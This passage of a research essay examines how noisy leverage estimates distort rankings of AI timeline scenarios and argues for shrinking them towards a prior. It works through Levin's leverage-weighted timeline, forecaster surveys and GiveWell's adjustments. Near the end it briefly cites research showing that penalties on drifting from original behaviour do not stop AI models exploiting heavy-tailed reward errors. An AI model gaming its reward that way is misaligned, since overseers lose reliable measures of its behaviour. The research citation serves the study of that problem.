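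If an author doesn't say whether a figure is raw or corrected, readers can look at how the author reached it. A product of several guesses is probably raw if the author never compares it with how much leverage usually differs between scenarios. An author who mentions lowering a calculated figure because it seemed implausible has made at least part of the correction. Readers can also ask what the author would expect a much more careful study to find. After a proper correction, the author should expect the same figure on average, so an author who expects a lower one is quoting a raw guess.

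The spread of a set of figures also helps show whether they have been corrected, because raw estimates vary more than real leverage and corrected ones vary less. If real leverage and errors both vary by a factor of three, raw estimates typically vary by a factor of 4.7 and corrected medians by 2.2. In a corrected set, the figures for poorly understood scenarios should also lie closer to the prior, unless their real leverage varies more. Two or three scenarios are too few for this comparison to be informative.

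Forethought's figures for the value of the future are hard to classify as either raw or already shrunk. Taylor and MacAskill multiplied their guesses and published the products without comparing them with a prior, which suggests the figures are raw. But each guess was a probability that already drew on its author's general knowledge, so a reader who applied the full correction might count some of that knowledge twice.

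Authors can prevent the confusion by publishing the raw figure, the prior and the weight. A reader who disagrees with the prior can then undo the correction, here by squaring 3.2 to recover 10, and apply a different prior.

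## How overestimated leverage pushes probable worlds down the ranking

Shrinkage changes leverage estimates, but planners rank scenarios by leverage multiplied by probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a scenario with probability P and estimated leverage L has the score

ln P + ln L

Suppose the planner trusts P as it stands, expects every scenario to have the same leverage before estimating it, and gives every estimate the same shrinkage weight, w. The corrected score is then

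ln P + w ln L

plus a constant that is the same for every scenario and so cannot affect the order. Since w is below 1, differences in leverage now count for less, while differences in probability still count in full.

If one scenario is k times as probable as another, the less probable one needs more than k^(1/w) times the estimated leverage to rank above it, where w is the weight. Without any correction (w = 1), a scenario half as probable as another needs more than twice the estimated leverage. It needs more than four times as much at a weight of 0.5, and more than 16 times as much at 0.25.

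In the first constructed example, the researcher guessed a multiplier of 5 and so wrongly ranked the early world first. A weight of 0.5 reduces that guess to 2.2, which puts the later world back in first place with 64%.

Overestimated leverage can push a more probable scenario down the ranking even when all the leverage guesses are equally rough. If planners ranked scenarios by leverage alone, shrinking the guesses equally to correct them would not change the order. But when the score also includes probability, the same correction can move a scenario that was slightly ahead because of its leverage below a more probable one.

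### Levin's leverage-weighted timeline

A published calculation shows how much the correction can matter. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), an article in Multiplier, a newsletter from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin argues that people planning around AI should ask when the most important decisions will happen, then adjust for how much influence they would have in each period. Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". It is a set of leverage-weighted shares with importance in place of probability.

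The importance figures come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. Levin gives the period before 2029 three times the leverage of 2029–36, and the period after 2036 a third of it. Multiplying importance by leverage gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, and dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the third row below. The last two rows shrink the multipliers towards equal leverage. At a weight of 0.5, for example, 3 becomes √3 ≈ 1.73 and 1/3 becomes 0.58.

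| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share, uncorrected | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Share at w = 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| Share at w = 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 21% | 32% |

The period after 2036 has the most decision importance but comes last in Levin's calculation. At a weight of 0.5, it is almost level with the leader. The period before 2029 ranks first only if the weight is above about 0.47. The 2029–32 period is narrowly ahead between about 0.43 and 0.47, and the period after 2036 ranks first below that.

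A weight of 0.47 means the errors are about 1.07 times as spread out as real leverage on the logarithmic scale. So if real leverage typically varies between periods by a factor of three, the first period loses its lead once guesses are typically off by more than a factor of about 3.2.

These are importance weights, so the 15% isn't the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2029. Greenblatt's chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 is higher, at about 25%. Levin explains the gap by noting that important decisions can come before or after an AI capability milestone. Some of these decisions have probably been made already, so part of the 15% may be impossible to influence now. One future can also contain important decisions in several periods, whereas scenarios in the strict sense are mutually exclusive.

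The periods' different lengths also affect their ranking. At the end of 2026, two years remain before 2029. The next two periods last four years each, roughly matching presidential terms, and the last has no end. Levin gives 2029–32 and 2033–36 the same multiplier, so a planner could reasonably combine them. The combined period would have 45% of the importance and a product of 45, level with the period before 2029, and would rank above that period at any weight below 1. The shares are more useful than the ranking here because combining two periods with equal leverage adds their shares without changing those of the other periods.

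### Levin's doubts about the multipliers

Levin took the multipliers from Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question. Levin says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong", but thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones.

If Levin means that the true multiplier is as likely to be above 3 as below it, then 3 is already a corrected median, and shrinking it again would correct twice. But the post doesn't compare the survey answers with how much leverage usually differs between periods, and nothing suggests that the respondents did so. Taking the median of several answers removes some of their individual errors, but not an error that the respondents shared or the error from applying their answers to a different question. Some correction therefore seems reasonable, but it is hard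 to say how much.

The first period ranks above 2029–32 as long as its multiplier is above 25/15, or about 1.67. A multiplier of 3 leaves some room for error, but other considerations could eliminate it. If the survey was only about reducing risk, planners would also need to consider how good the future would be without a takeover. MacAskill's figures in Forethought's note make that future 1.54 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. The dates don't match Levin's periods exactly, but dividing 3 by 1.54 gives a rough multiplier of 1.9. The first period would then stay ahead only at weights above about 0.77.

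Levin applies the shares to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. The degree would make this person 40% more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036, but they would do no work before 2029. On decision importance alone, the degree is slightly better, at 1.4 × 45 = 63 points against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting work immediately. With the uncorrected multipliers, starting work immediately is worth 90 and the degree is still worth 63, so Levin concludes that this person should skip the degree.

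The case for starting immediately holds up better under the correction than the ranking of periods does. Starting immediately is worth 71 at a weight of 0.5 and 65 at a weight of 0.25, compared with 63 for the degree. The degree becomes the better choice only at weights below 0.17, when the errors would be more than twice as spread out as real leverage. The comparison is between all the work before 2029 and a 40% improvement afterwards, so it doesn't depend on which period ranks first.

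A single multiplier per period may also be too simple. In a footnote, Levin says a degree is a fairly flexible investment. It loses value in later periods because more people will be working on the problem by then, but it remains useful if AI develops in an unexpected way. Research aimed at a late arrival has the further disadvantage of depending on a guess about what AI development will look like. A multiplier of 1/3 could therefore be too low for the degree and too high for the research, even if it is right on average.

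In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney makes a smaller adjustment in the same direction. After weighing several arguments for early and late scenarios, Delaney suggests planning for timelines at about the 30th percentile, the date by which arrival is 30% likely. Delaney calls this very simplistic and says that, in theory, planners should weight their impact in each timeline by its likelihood.

The suggestion implies a multiplier if we assume that leverage takes only two values, one for the earliest 30% of timelines and one for the rest. For half of the leverage-weighted total to fall in the earliest 30%, leverage there must be 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as high as in the rest. A weight of 0.5 reduces the multiplier to 1.5 and moves the halfway point from the 30th percentile to the 42nd, most of the way back to the median.

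### One probable world and four improbable ones

Levin's example shows how the correction changes a given set of numbers, but not whether the corrected order is right, because the true leverage is unknown. Suppose instead that one world has a 60% probability and a known leverage of 1. Four other worlds have a 10% probability each, and their true leverage is also 1, but the planner has to guess it. The probable world should rank first by a wide margin, since its probability times its true leverage is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for each of the others.

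An improbable world takes first place if the planner guesses that its leverage is above 6. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with spread σ and are independent, the chance that at least one of the four guesses is that high is

1 − Φ(ln 6 / σ)⁴

where Φ is again the chance that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The second column of the table gives the results. In the third column, the planner's guess for the probable world is as rough as the others.

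| Guesses typically off by | Improbable world ranks first, probable world's leverage known | Improbable world ranks first, all five equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 19% | 31% |
| A factor of 5 | 43% | 47% |
| A factor of 10 | 63% | 58% |

When the probable world's leverage is known, any improbable world that ranks first must look more than six times as good as it is. A planner who puts all their effort into that world gets a sixth of the value they could have had. With guesses off by a factor of five, this happens often enough that the planner loses 36% of the achievable value on average.

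Errors of a factor of three also raise the average sum of the four products from 0.4 to 0.73, because overestimating by a given factor adds more than underestimating by the same factor subtracts. A planner who divides effort in proportion to the products, instead of choosing a single world, will therefore tend to give the improbable worlds too much.

A planner who knew that real leverage was equal would ignore the guesses. But even a prior that allows for too much variation in leverage removes most of the problem. Suppose the planner wrongly believes that real leverage typically varies by a factor of three, and the guesses are off by a factor of five. Each guess then gets a weight of 0.32. If the planner ranks worlds using corrected means, which suit an expected-value calculation, an improbable world ranks first about 1% of the time instead of 43%.

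The case exaggerates the problem in some ways. Real leverage is unlikely to be exactly equal across worlds, and the four improbable worlds may share assumptions, which would make a very high guess for at least one of them less likely. However, four is a small number of alternatives. If a planner divides the same 40% among eight worlds at 5% each, there are more guesses, but each world is less likely to displace the probable one because its guess would have to exceed 12.

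### Why probability needs less correction

So far the planner has shrunk only leverage. If the planner also shrinks differences in log probability, multiplying them by a weight v, the corrected score is v ln P + w ln L. The correction favours probable worlds only if v is larger than w. If the weights are equal, the order stays the same and the shares move closer together. With both weights at 0.5, Levin's shares become 34%, 25%, 23% and 18%, and the period before 2029 remains first.

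People disagree about the probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil uses the term to mean rapid AI-driven progress that produces systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. In odds, Erdil's estimate is 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's is better than even, a difference of at least a factor of four. Levin's multiplier for the same period is only 3, so switching forecasters could change a planner's ranking more than ignoring leverage altogether would.

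Probabilities may still need less shrinking than leverage estimates, because a forecaster who gives 20% is supposed to have already combined general knowledge with the specific evidence. If events that the forecaster puts at 20% happen 20% of the time, those forecasts are well calibrated and need no further correction. A leverage figure produced by multiplying several guesses usually hasn't been adjusted for general knowledge in this way.

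The possible errors are also smaller when planners divide the future into a few broad periods. If they give a period a 25% probability, its true probability can be at most four times as high, because it can't exceed 100%. Tiny probabilities can be too low by much larger factors. In the surveys behind the simulation in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), forecasters in the same group gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude. A planner comparing very specific futures, each with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand, may need to correct both probability and leverage heavily.

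Researchers can also check forecasts against events, sometimes within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. If that pattern continues, the remedy is to move probability towards earlier dates rather than shrink all the probabilities towards equality, because the error mostly goes in one direction.

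### When the probable world isn't underrated

The correction can lower a probable world's share if its own leverage estimate is too high. In the constructed case where all five guesses are off by a factor of three, the probable world still ranks first 69% of the time. When it does, its leverage is typically overestimated by a factor of about 1.6, because the planner has again selected partly for overestimation. Rough guesses make the probable world more likely to lose first place wrongly, but its estimated value isn't always too low.

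Effort can achieve little even in a probable world, if that world will almost certainly go well whatever the planner does. Suppose a planner puts the chance of success in the 60% world at 50%, when it is really 97%. On the logistic curve, the real slope is 0.029 instead of 0.25, so the planner has overestimated leverage there by a factor of 8.6. The world's probability times its real leverage is 0.6 × 0.029 ≈ 0.017, which is below the 0.025 of a 10% world where the chance of success really is 50%.

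If some guesses are rougher than others, the result depends on which ones. With Levin's numbers, for example, the guess for the period after 2036 might deserve a weight of only 0.25, and the guess for the period before 2029 a weight of 0.5. The later period's multiplier then rises from 1/3 to 0.76, and that period comes first with about 30% of the total. If the weights are swapped, 2029–32 comes first. A poorly understood scenario can therefore gain from the correction if its estimated leverage was low.

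Large real differences in leverage also weaken the argument. Suppose real leverage typically varies by a factor of ten and guesses are typically off by a factor of three. The weight is then 0.81, and a guess of 10 for one of the 10% worlds has a corrected median of 6.5. That world needs only 6 to outrank the 60% world, so the planner would be right to put the improbable world first.

The prior can also favour some periods over others. Levin cites Greenblatt's arguments that short timelines are more neglected and easier to plan for. Someone convinced by those arguments before considering any survey numbers might start with a prior multiplier of 2 for the period before 2029 and 1/2 for the period after 2036. Shrinking towards those figures leaves the first period ranked first at every weight, with a 37% share at a weight of 0.5. A planner who uses this prior can't also count the same arguments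 as evidence for the estimate of 3.

### Short timelines as the probable world

The argument favors late scenarios only if they are the probable ones, and several forecasters now think they are not. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer a fully automated research staff to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI systems will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

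The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the forecasters' model, such a large effect by November had less than a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive settings. The forecasters call the analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

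Others have also moved towards early dates, though not always as far. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expects human-level AI within two to three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

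Someone who accepts these forecasts might give the period before 2029 much more than 15% of decision importance. Suppose, hypothetically, that the four weights are 35%, 30%, 15% and 20%. With Levin's multipliers, the first period has both the most importance and the most leverage, so it leads at every shrinkage weight. Overestimated leverage can no longer put the wrong period first, but it can still exaggerate the lead. A shrinkage weight of 0.5 lowers the first period's share from 67% to 52%, so here the correction takes importance away from the probable world.

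The first period leads whenever a planner gives it more than 32% of the importance and keeps the other three in Levin's proportions, so this result doesn't require weights as high as 35%. But forecasts of capability don't translate directly into decision importance. Greenblatt gave even odds of full automation of AI research by March 2031, but placed 60% of decision importance after 2032. A planner who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may still think many decisions about how to use such systems will come later.

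The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports very different forecasts from a large panel of experts surveyed that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% suggests only about a 20% chance overall by 2039.

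The dates are late partly because the definition is demanding. It requires a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey also predates METR's report, and Todd's comparison gives some reason to think that experts and superforecasters still underestimate the pace of AI progress.

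Someone who trusts the panel more might use, for example, importance weights of 3%, 7%, 10% and 80%. The period after 2036 then comes first even with Levin's uncorrected multipliers. It has a 51% share, and correcting the multipliers with a weight of 0.5 raises this to 68%. The correction changes the order for people in between, such as Levin, whose importance weights favour late periods by about as much as the leverage estimates favour early ones. The same period stays first for this planner, as it does for the one with very short timelines.

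Policy could also move someone from one group to another. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume no substantial slowdown, and Mowshowitz points out that coordinated pacing or a pause would lengthen timelines. He also argues that a good plan for 2027 needs a fallback in case events take longer. If an agreement to slow down became likely, late periods would become more probable, and a planner would have to recalculate the shares even if no leverage estimate changed.

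## Where the prior and the error spread come from

The period before 2029 leads Levin's ranking only if the shrinkage weight is above about 0.47. That weight depends on how much real leverage varies between scenarios (τ) and how far estimates of it tend to be off (σ). The corrected figure also depends on the prior. Nobody has observed any of these for AI scenarios, so planners have to infer them from a model of leverage, the scatter of existing estimates, or general views about how much influence anyone is likely to have.

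### Starting from equal leverage

The simplest prior gives every scenario the same expected leverage. This is safer than giving every scenario the same probability, because it depends less on how a planner divides up the future. If the planner splits the 2030s into ten separate years, equal probabilities would give the decade ten times the weight it had as a single scenario, while equal expected leverage would give each year the leverage the decade had.

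The prior also needs a spread, and the logistic curve gives a rough way to find one. Suppose a planner thinks that a scenario's chance of success, p, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. The variance of the logarithm of the slope is then

Var[ln p(1 − p)] = 4 − π²/3 ≈ 0.71

so the slope typically varies by a factor of about 2.3. If the progress that a unit of effort buys also varies by a factor of two, independently of the slope, leverage as a whole varies by a factor of three.

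The ranking can depend on whether the planner thinks nearly hopeless and nearly safe worlds are realistic. If the planner rules them out, so that every chance of success is between 20% and 80%, the slope typically varies by only 14%, and leverage as a whole by a factor of two. For guesses that are off by a factor of three, the weight then falls from 0.50 to 0.29, which is enough to move Levin's first period out of first place.

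### Inferring the spread from many estimates

Statisticians often estimate the prior from the same data they want to correct, a method called empirical Bayes. A set of estimates varies partly because the scenarios differ and partly because the estimates are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two variances add, so

τ² = variance of the estimates − σ²

In a hypothetical example, a planner estimates multipliers of 1/8, 1/2, 1, 2 and 8 for five scenarios. In doublings, these are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, and dividing by four (one less than the number of estimates) gives a variance of 5. The rest of the calculation depends on how large the planner thinks the errors are.

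| Guesses typically off by | Error variance, in doublings² | Variance left for real leverage | Shrinkage weight | Corrected value of the estimate of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 5.3 |
| A factor of 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| A factor of 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| A factor of 5 | 5.4 | None | 0 | 1.0 |

A planner who underestimates the errors also overestimates the real differences between scenarios, because the planner attributes the rest of the variance to them. Lowering the assumed typical error from a factor of four to a factor of two raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.80. If the true spread were held at a factor of two, the weight would rise only to 0.50.

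Five estimates are also too few to pin down the weight. Even if the planner knew that errors were typically a factor of three, and everything followed bell curves, a 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from 0 to 0.94. Fifty estimates with the same variance would narrow it to between 0.28 and 0.68, but nobody seems to have published fifty comparable estimates of scenario leverage. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests a hierarchical approach, which treats the prior as uncertain and infers it from all the estimates together. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the planner still needs a figure for σ.

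One way to estimate the error spread, σ, is to compare different people's estimates of the same thing. If two people's errors are independent, the gap between their estimates has a spread of √2 × σ. Taylor estimated that the future is 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimated 1.54 times. Taken at face value, that gap implies a typical error of only 13%.

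But the gap between two people's estimates reflects only the errors they don't share. If their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, the same gap implies that each ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and if ρ is 0.99, by a factor of 3.5. Taylor and MacAskill worked together, so the small gap between their figures is weak evidence of how large σ is. Estimates from people who have never discussed the question would be more useful.

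### Priors on unusual influence

Another approach starts from how rarely anyone has extraordinary influence. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill calls one period more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the long-run future would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be spent on direct work, to someone like them in the first period than in the second. This is close to leverage, but it compares periods of history instead of scenarios.

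MacAskill supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes the expected future a million centuries long. If every century is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a 1 in a million chance. Counting only the first tenth of that future raises the chance to 1 in 100,000.

Raising that prior to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill guesses that the actual arguments raise the odds by a factor of at most 100, since people in perhaps one past century in a hundred would have had similar reasons to think their own time was decisive. The claim would then have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill adds that reaching a conclusion as striking as this claim is itself a reason to suspect the reasoning, just as someone who deals a deck in perfect order should suspect that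 nobody shuffled it.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that the prior should decline over time, because an early extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would prevent a later one. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to measure history in lives, and about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule, which is thousands of times as high as MacAskill's.

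MacAskill objected that the same rule would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would also add up to 3/4 rather than 1. Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to such cases when the total population is known. He also objected that MacAskill's prior almost rules out extinction or lock-in during the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence. Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask, since Ord's prior is for when a decisive event first happens and MacAskill's is for when influence peaks.

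Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, disputes how to calculate the prior that this century is the most influential one left. If N is the number of centuries left, including this one, the prior should be the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain. The average of N is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential one left, so the prior should be just over 10%. Mogensen leaves out past centuries because people deciding whether to spend resources now or save them need to compare this century only with later ones.

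These priors don't help us judge whether a 2027 scenario has more leverage than a 2045 one. Both scenarios fall in the same century, so a general doubt about this century's influence lowers both leverage estimates by the same factor and cancels in the multiplier. The doubt matters more to someone choosing between AI safety work now and saving money for a later century.

The base-rate argument is also much weaker for a short list of scenarios than for a million centuries. One of five scenarios must have the highest leverage, so each starts with a 20% chance, and modest evidence could make the early one the most likely. The claim that one scenario is far ahead of the rest does require strong evidence. If real leverage typically varies by a factor of three and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a scenario has about a 1 in 55 chance of having more than 10 times the typical leverage,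 and about a 1 in 5,400 chance of having more than 50 times.

MacAskill's other main argument, which may bear on scenarios more directly, is that people's ability to influence the long-run future has grown with their knowledge. As recently as 1990, even an altruist would not have known about risks from AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, people will have had two more decades to learn, so money saved for that scenario might achieve more than money spent on it today. This is a reason to delay some spending, but it doesn't raise the leverage of work done now.

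### Sceptical adjustments in charity evaluation

Charity evaluators have argued about priors for longer than people planning for AI have. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who rank charities by explicit calculations based on rough guesses. He argued that such donors would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if they guessed that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives.

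Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70. Karnofsky notes that the site gives no formal reason for choosing ten, and believes that an earlier change to this number dramatically rearranged the site's rankings.

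He also shows that a larger claim can deserve less weight. If an estimate is X, its error spread is also X, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the corrected value is

X / (X² + 1)

which falls as X grows beyond 1. The same thing happens to leverage if bigger multipliers come from rougher guesses. Suppose that real leverage typically varies by a factor of three, and that a claimed multiplier of 3 is typically off by a factor of 3, a claim of 10 by a factor of 10 and a claim of 100 by a factor of 100. The corrected medians are 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3.

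Karnofsky thinks people can rarely make the adjustment by explicit calculation, even with these formulas. A prior for a deworming charity could come from the average deworming charity, health charity or charity of any kind, and nobody knows any of those averages. A prior for leverage could come from other AI scenarios, other research fields or everything the planner has worked on before. He prefers an intuitive prior, openly described as an intuition, because it can draw on more experience than anyone can write down. He puts more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

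A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior matters. Barry started from an estimate that charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of them do that well. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

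GiveWell's estimate for deworming is an example of this kind of adjustment. A trial in Kenya found an income gain of about 11%, while GiveWell's prior, based on evidence about health and other possible causes, was about 1% (Cohen 2023, *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*). Combining the two gave a best guess of 1.4%, so GiveWell multiplies the trial result by 0.13.

The shrinkage weight on the trial is only about 0.04 in plain units, lower than the 0.13 because part of the 1.4% comes from the prior. With the same weight, a prior of 2% would have raised the best guess to about 2.4%, so doubling the prior would make the programme look about two thirds more valuable.

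Cohen also corrected the trial's three follow-up surveys separately. The multiplier was 0.07 for the first survey, which found the largest effect, and 0.19 for the last, which found the smallest. The correction reduced the ratio of the largest effect to the smallest from 3.5 to 1.2. Cohen says these adjustments depend on judgment calls, even though GiveWell had a randomised trial with about 20 years of follow-ups. Planners have no comparable data on leverage. Applying the 0.13 multiplier to every scenario wouldn't help them either, because a uniform discount doesn't change the ranking.

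GiveWell argues in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that sceptical adjustments to important inputs already deal with most of the optimizer's curse, though it admits that it hasn't made them consistently. A planner could likewise discount a guess about how much progress a year of research produces, for example, before multiplying it by other inputs.

### The objection that the prior is invented

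Christian Smith, who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, doubts that such corrections work without good data. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organisation with long records of its estimates and the measured results, but most causes that effective altruists consider have no such records. He calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has.

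Christian Smith illustrates invented numbers by estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. He argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution, and that an intuitive prior like Karnofsky's is ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. He adds that if Karnofsky could really describe his prior, he could put it into the formula. Christian Smith prefers to look for options that seem good under several different models, test those models where results come quickly, and learn more about the subject.

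One reader replied that this advice would be just as good for someone evaluating randomly chosen projects, so it doesn't address the optimizer's curse in particular. The reader added that priors are as hard to attack as they are to defend, and that someone unsure which prior to use can average several. Christian Smith answered that he objected only to using Bayesian methods where people can't quantify what matters.

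Another reader pointed out that the proof behind the correction holds for any prior, including one that has nothing to do with reality. To put numbers on that reader's coin example, suppose someone assumes that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, then flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each. There is a 62% chance that at least one coin lands heads every time. The formula then gives that coin a 92% chance of heads on the next flip, when the real chance is 50%. The first reader replied that a bad prior should be replaced with a better one, but that helps only if the evidence shows which prior is better.

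A poorly chosen correction can still be better than none. If a planner uses a weight v when the right weight is w, the average squared error on the logarithmic scale is

v²σ² + (1 − v)²τ²

This error is smallest when v equals w and grows with the square of the distance between them. Leaving the estimates alone means using a weight of 1, so a correction improves accuracy whenever v is between 2w − 1 and 1. If the right weight is 0.5 or less, any weight between 0 and 1 is an improvement. But if the right weight is 0.8, a planner who uses 0.5 does worse than one who makes no correction.

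Correction can improve the estimates even when the prior is badly centred. If real leverage and errors both vary by a factor of three, and the prior's centre is also wrong by a factor of three, then giving the raw estimate any weight between 1/3 and 1 still produces more accurate results than no correction.

This argument supports mild shrinkage when a planner has good reason to think the errors are large. But it is about average accuracy, and a planner who invents a different weight for each scenario can produce almost any ranking. A reader of Christian Smith's essay suggested trying a range of reasonable priors and favouring the options that depend least on which prior is used. In Levin's example, the case for skipping the degree holds at any weight above 0.17, so it is much less sensitive to an invented prior than the claim that the period before 2029 ranks first.

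### Long tails

The shrinkage formula assumes both real leverage and errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. For very high estimates, this assumption can matter more than the exact weight.

In the charity simulations, skewing the distribution of real effects to the right made little difference, but giving it very long tails almost removed the overestimate. A comment on *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* similarly concludes that if true values have thicker tails than errors, the curse is not a serious problem for someone who only wants the right ranking.

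Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it, by modelling a measure as the true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, selecting for ever higher scores is safe, but if it is heavy-tailed, one should not select too hard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the idea to AI models trained on human feedback. It shows that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour, does not solve the problem when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

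The table below uses constructed numbers to show how much the tails could matter for leverage. The columns differ only in their tails. In every column, half of all errors are within a factor of 2.1, and half of all scenarios have real leverage within a factor of 2.1 of the typical value. The long-tailed distribution is the Cauchy, which is an extreme case. The corrected figures are averages on the logarithmic scale.

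| Estimated multiplier | Corrected, bell curves for both | Corrected, long-tailed real leverage | Corrected, long-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 27 | 5.2 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 81 | 9.0 | 41 | 2.0 |
| 729 | 27 | 490 | 1.5 |

A planner can take a very high estimate almost literally when real leverage has long tails. But if the errors have long tails, an estimate of 729 is much more likely to come from a huge mistake than from huge leverage, so the planner learns almost nothing about the scenario from it.

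Leverage probably resembles the last column more than the one before it. The slope of the logistic curve can't exceed 0.25. If chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the median slope is 0.19, so no scenario's slope can be more than a third above the median. Errors in estimates of leverage as a whole have no such limit, and mixing careful and rough guesses gives them long tails.

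The case is not certain, because real leverage has other components. Someone who expects to run the safety team at the leading AI company in one scenario, and to have no influence in the others, could really have a multiplier in the hundreds. The errors also depend on the true values, whereas Thomas and Kwa assume independence. A planner can overestimate the slope 25-fold in a world with a 1% chance of success, but not at all in one with a 50% chance.

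The choice of assumption hardly matters for Levin's multiplier of 3, since all three give a corrected figure between 1.6 and 1.9. But for a multiplier of 81, the corrected figure could be 2 or 41 depending on the assumption, and looking for a mistake in the calculation would help more than refining the weight.

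## What the correction changes in dividing effort

Whether a corrected leverage estimate should change a plan depends on how quickly returns fall as more effort goes into a scenario. With constant returns, the hundredth year of work on a scenario achieves as much as the first, so all effort should go to the scenario with the highest probability times leverage. A correction then matters only if it changes which scenario ranks first. In Levin's four-period example, a shrinkage weight of 0.5 cuts the pre-2029 period's share from 44% to 28%, but a planner with constant returns would still put everything there. If returns diminish, every scenario should usually get something, and any correction moves some effort.

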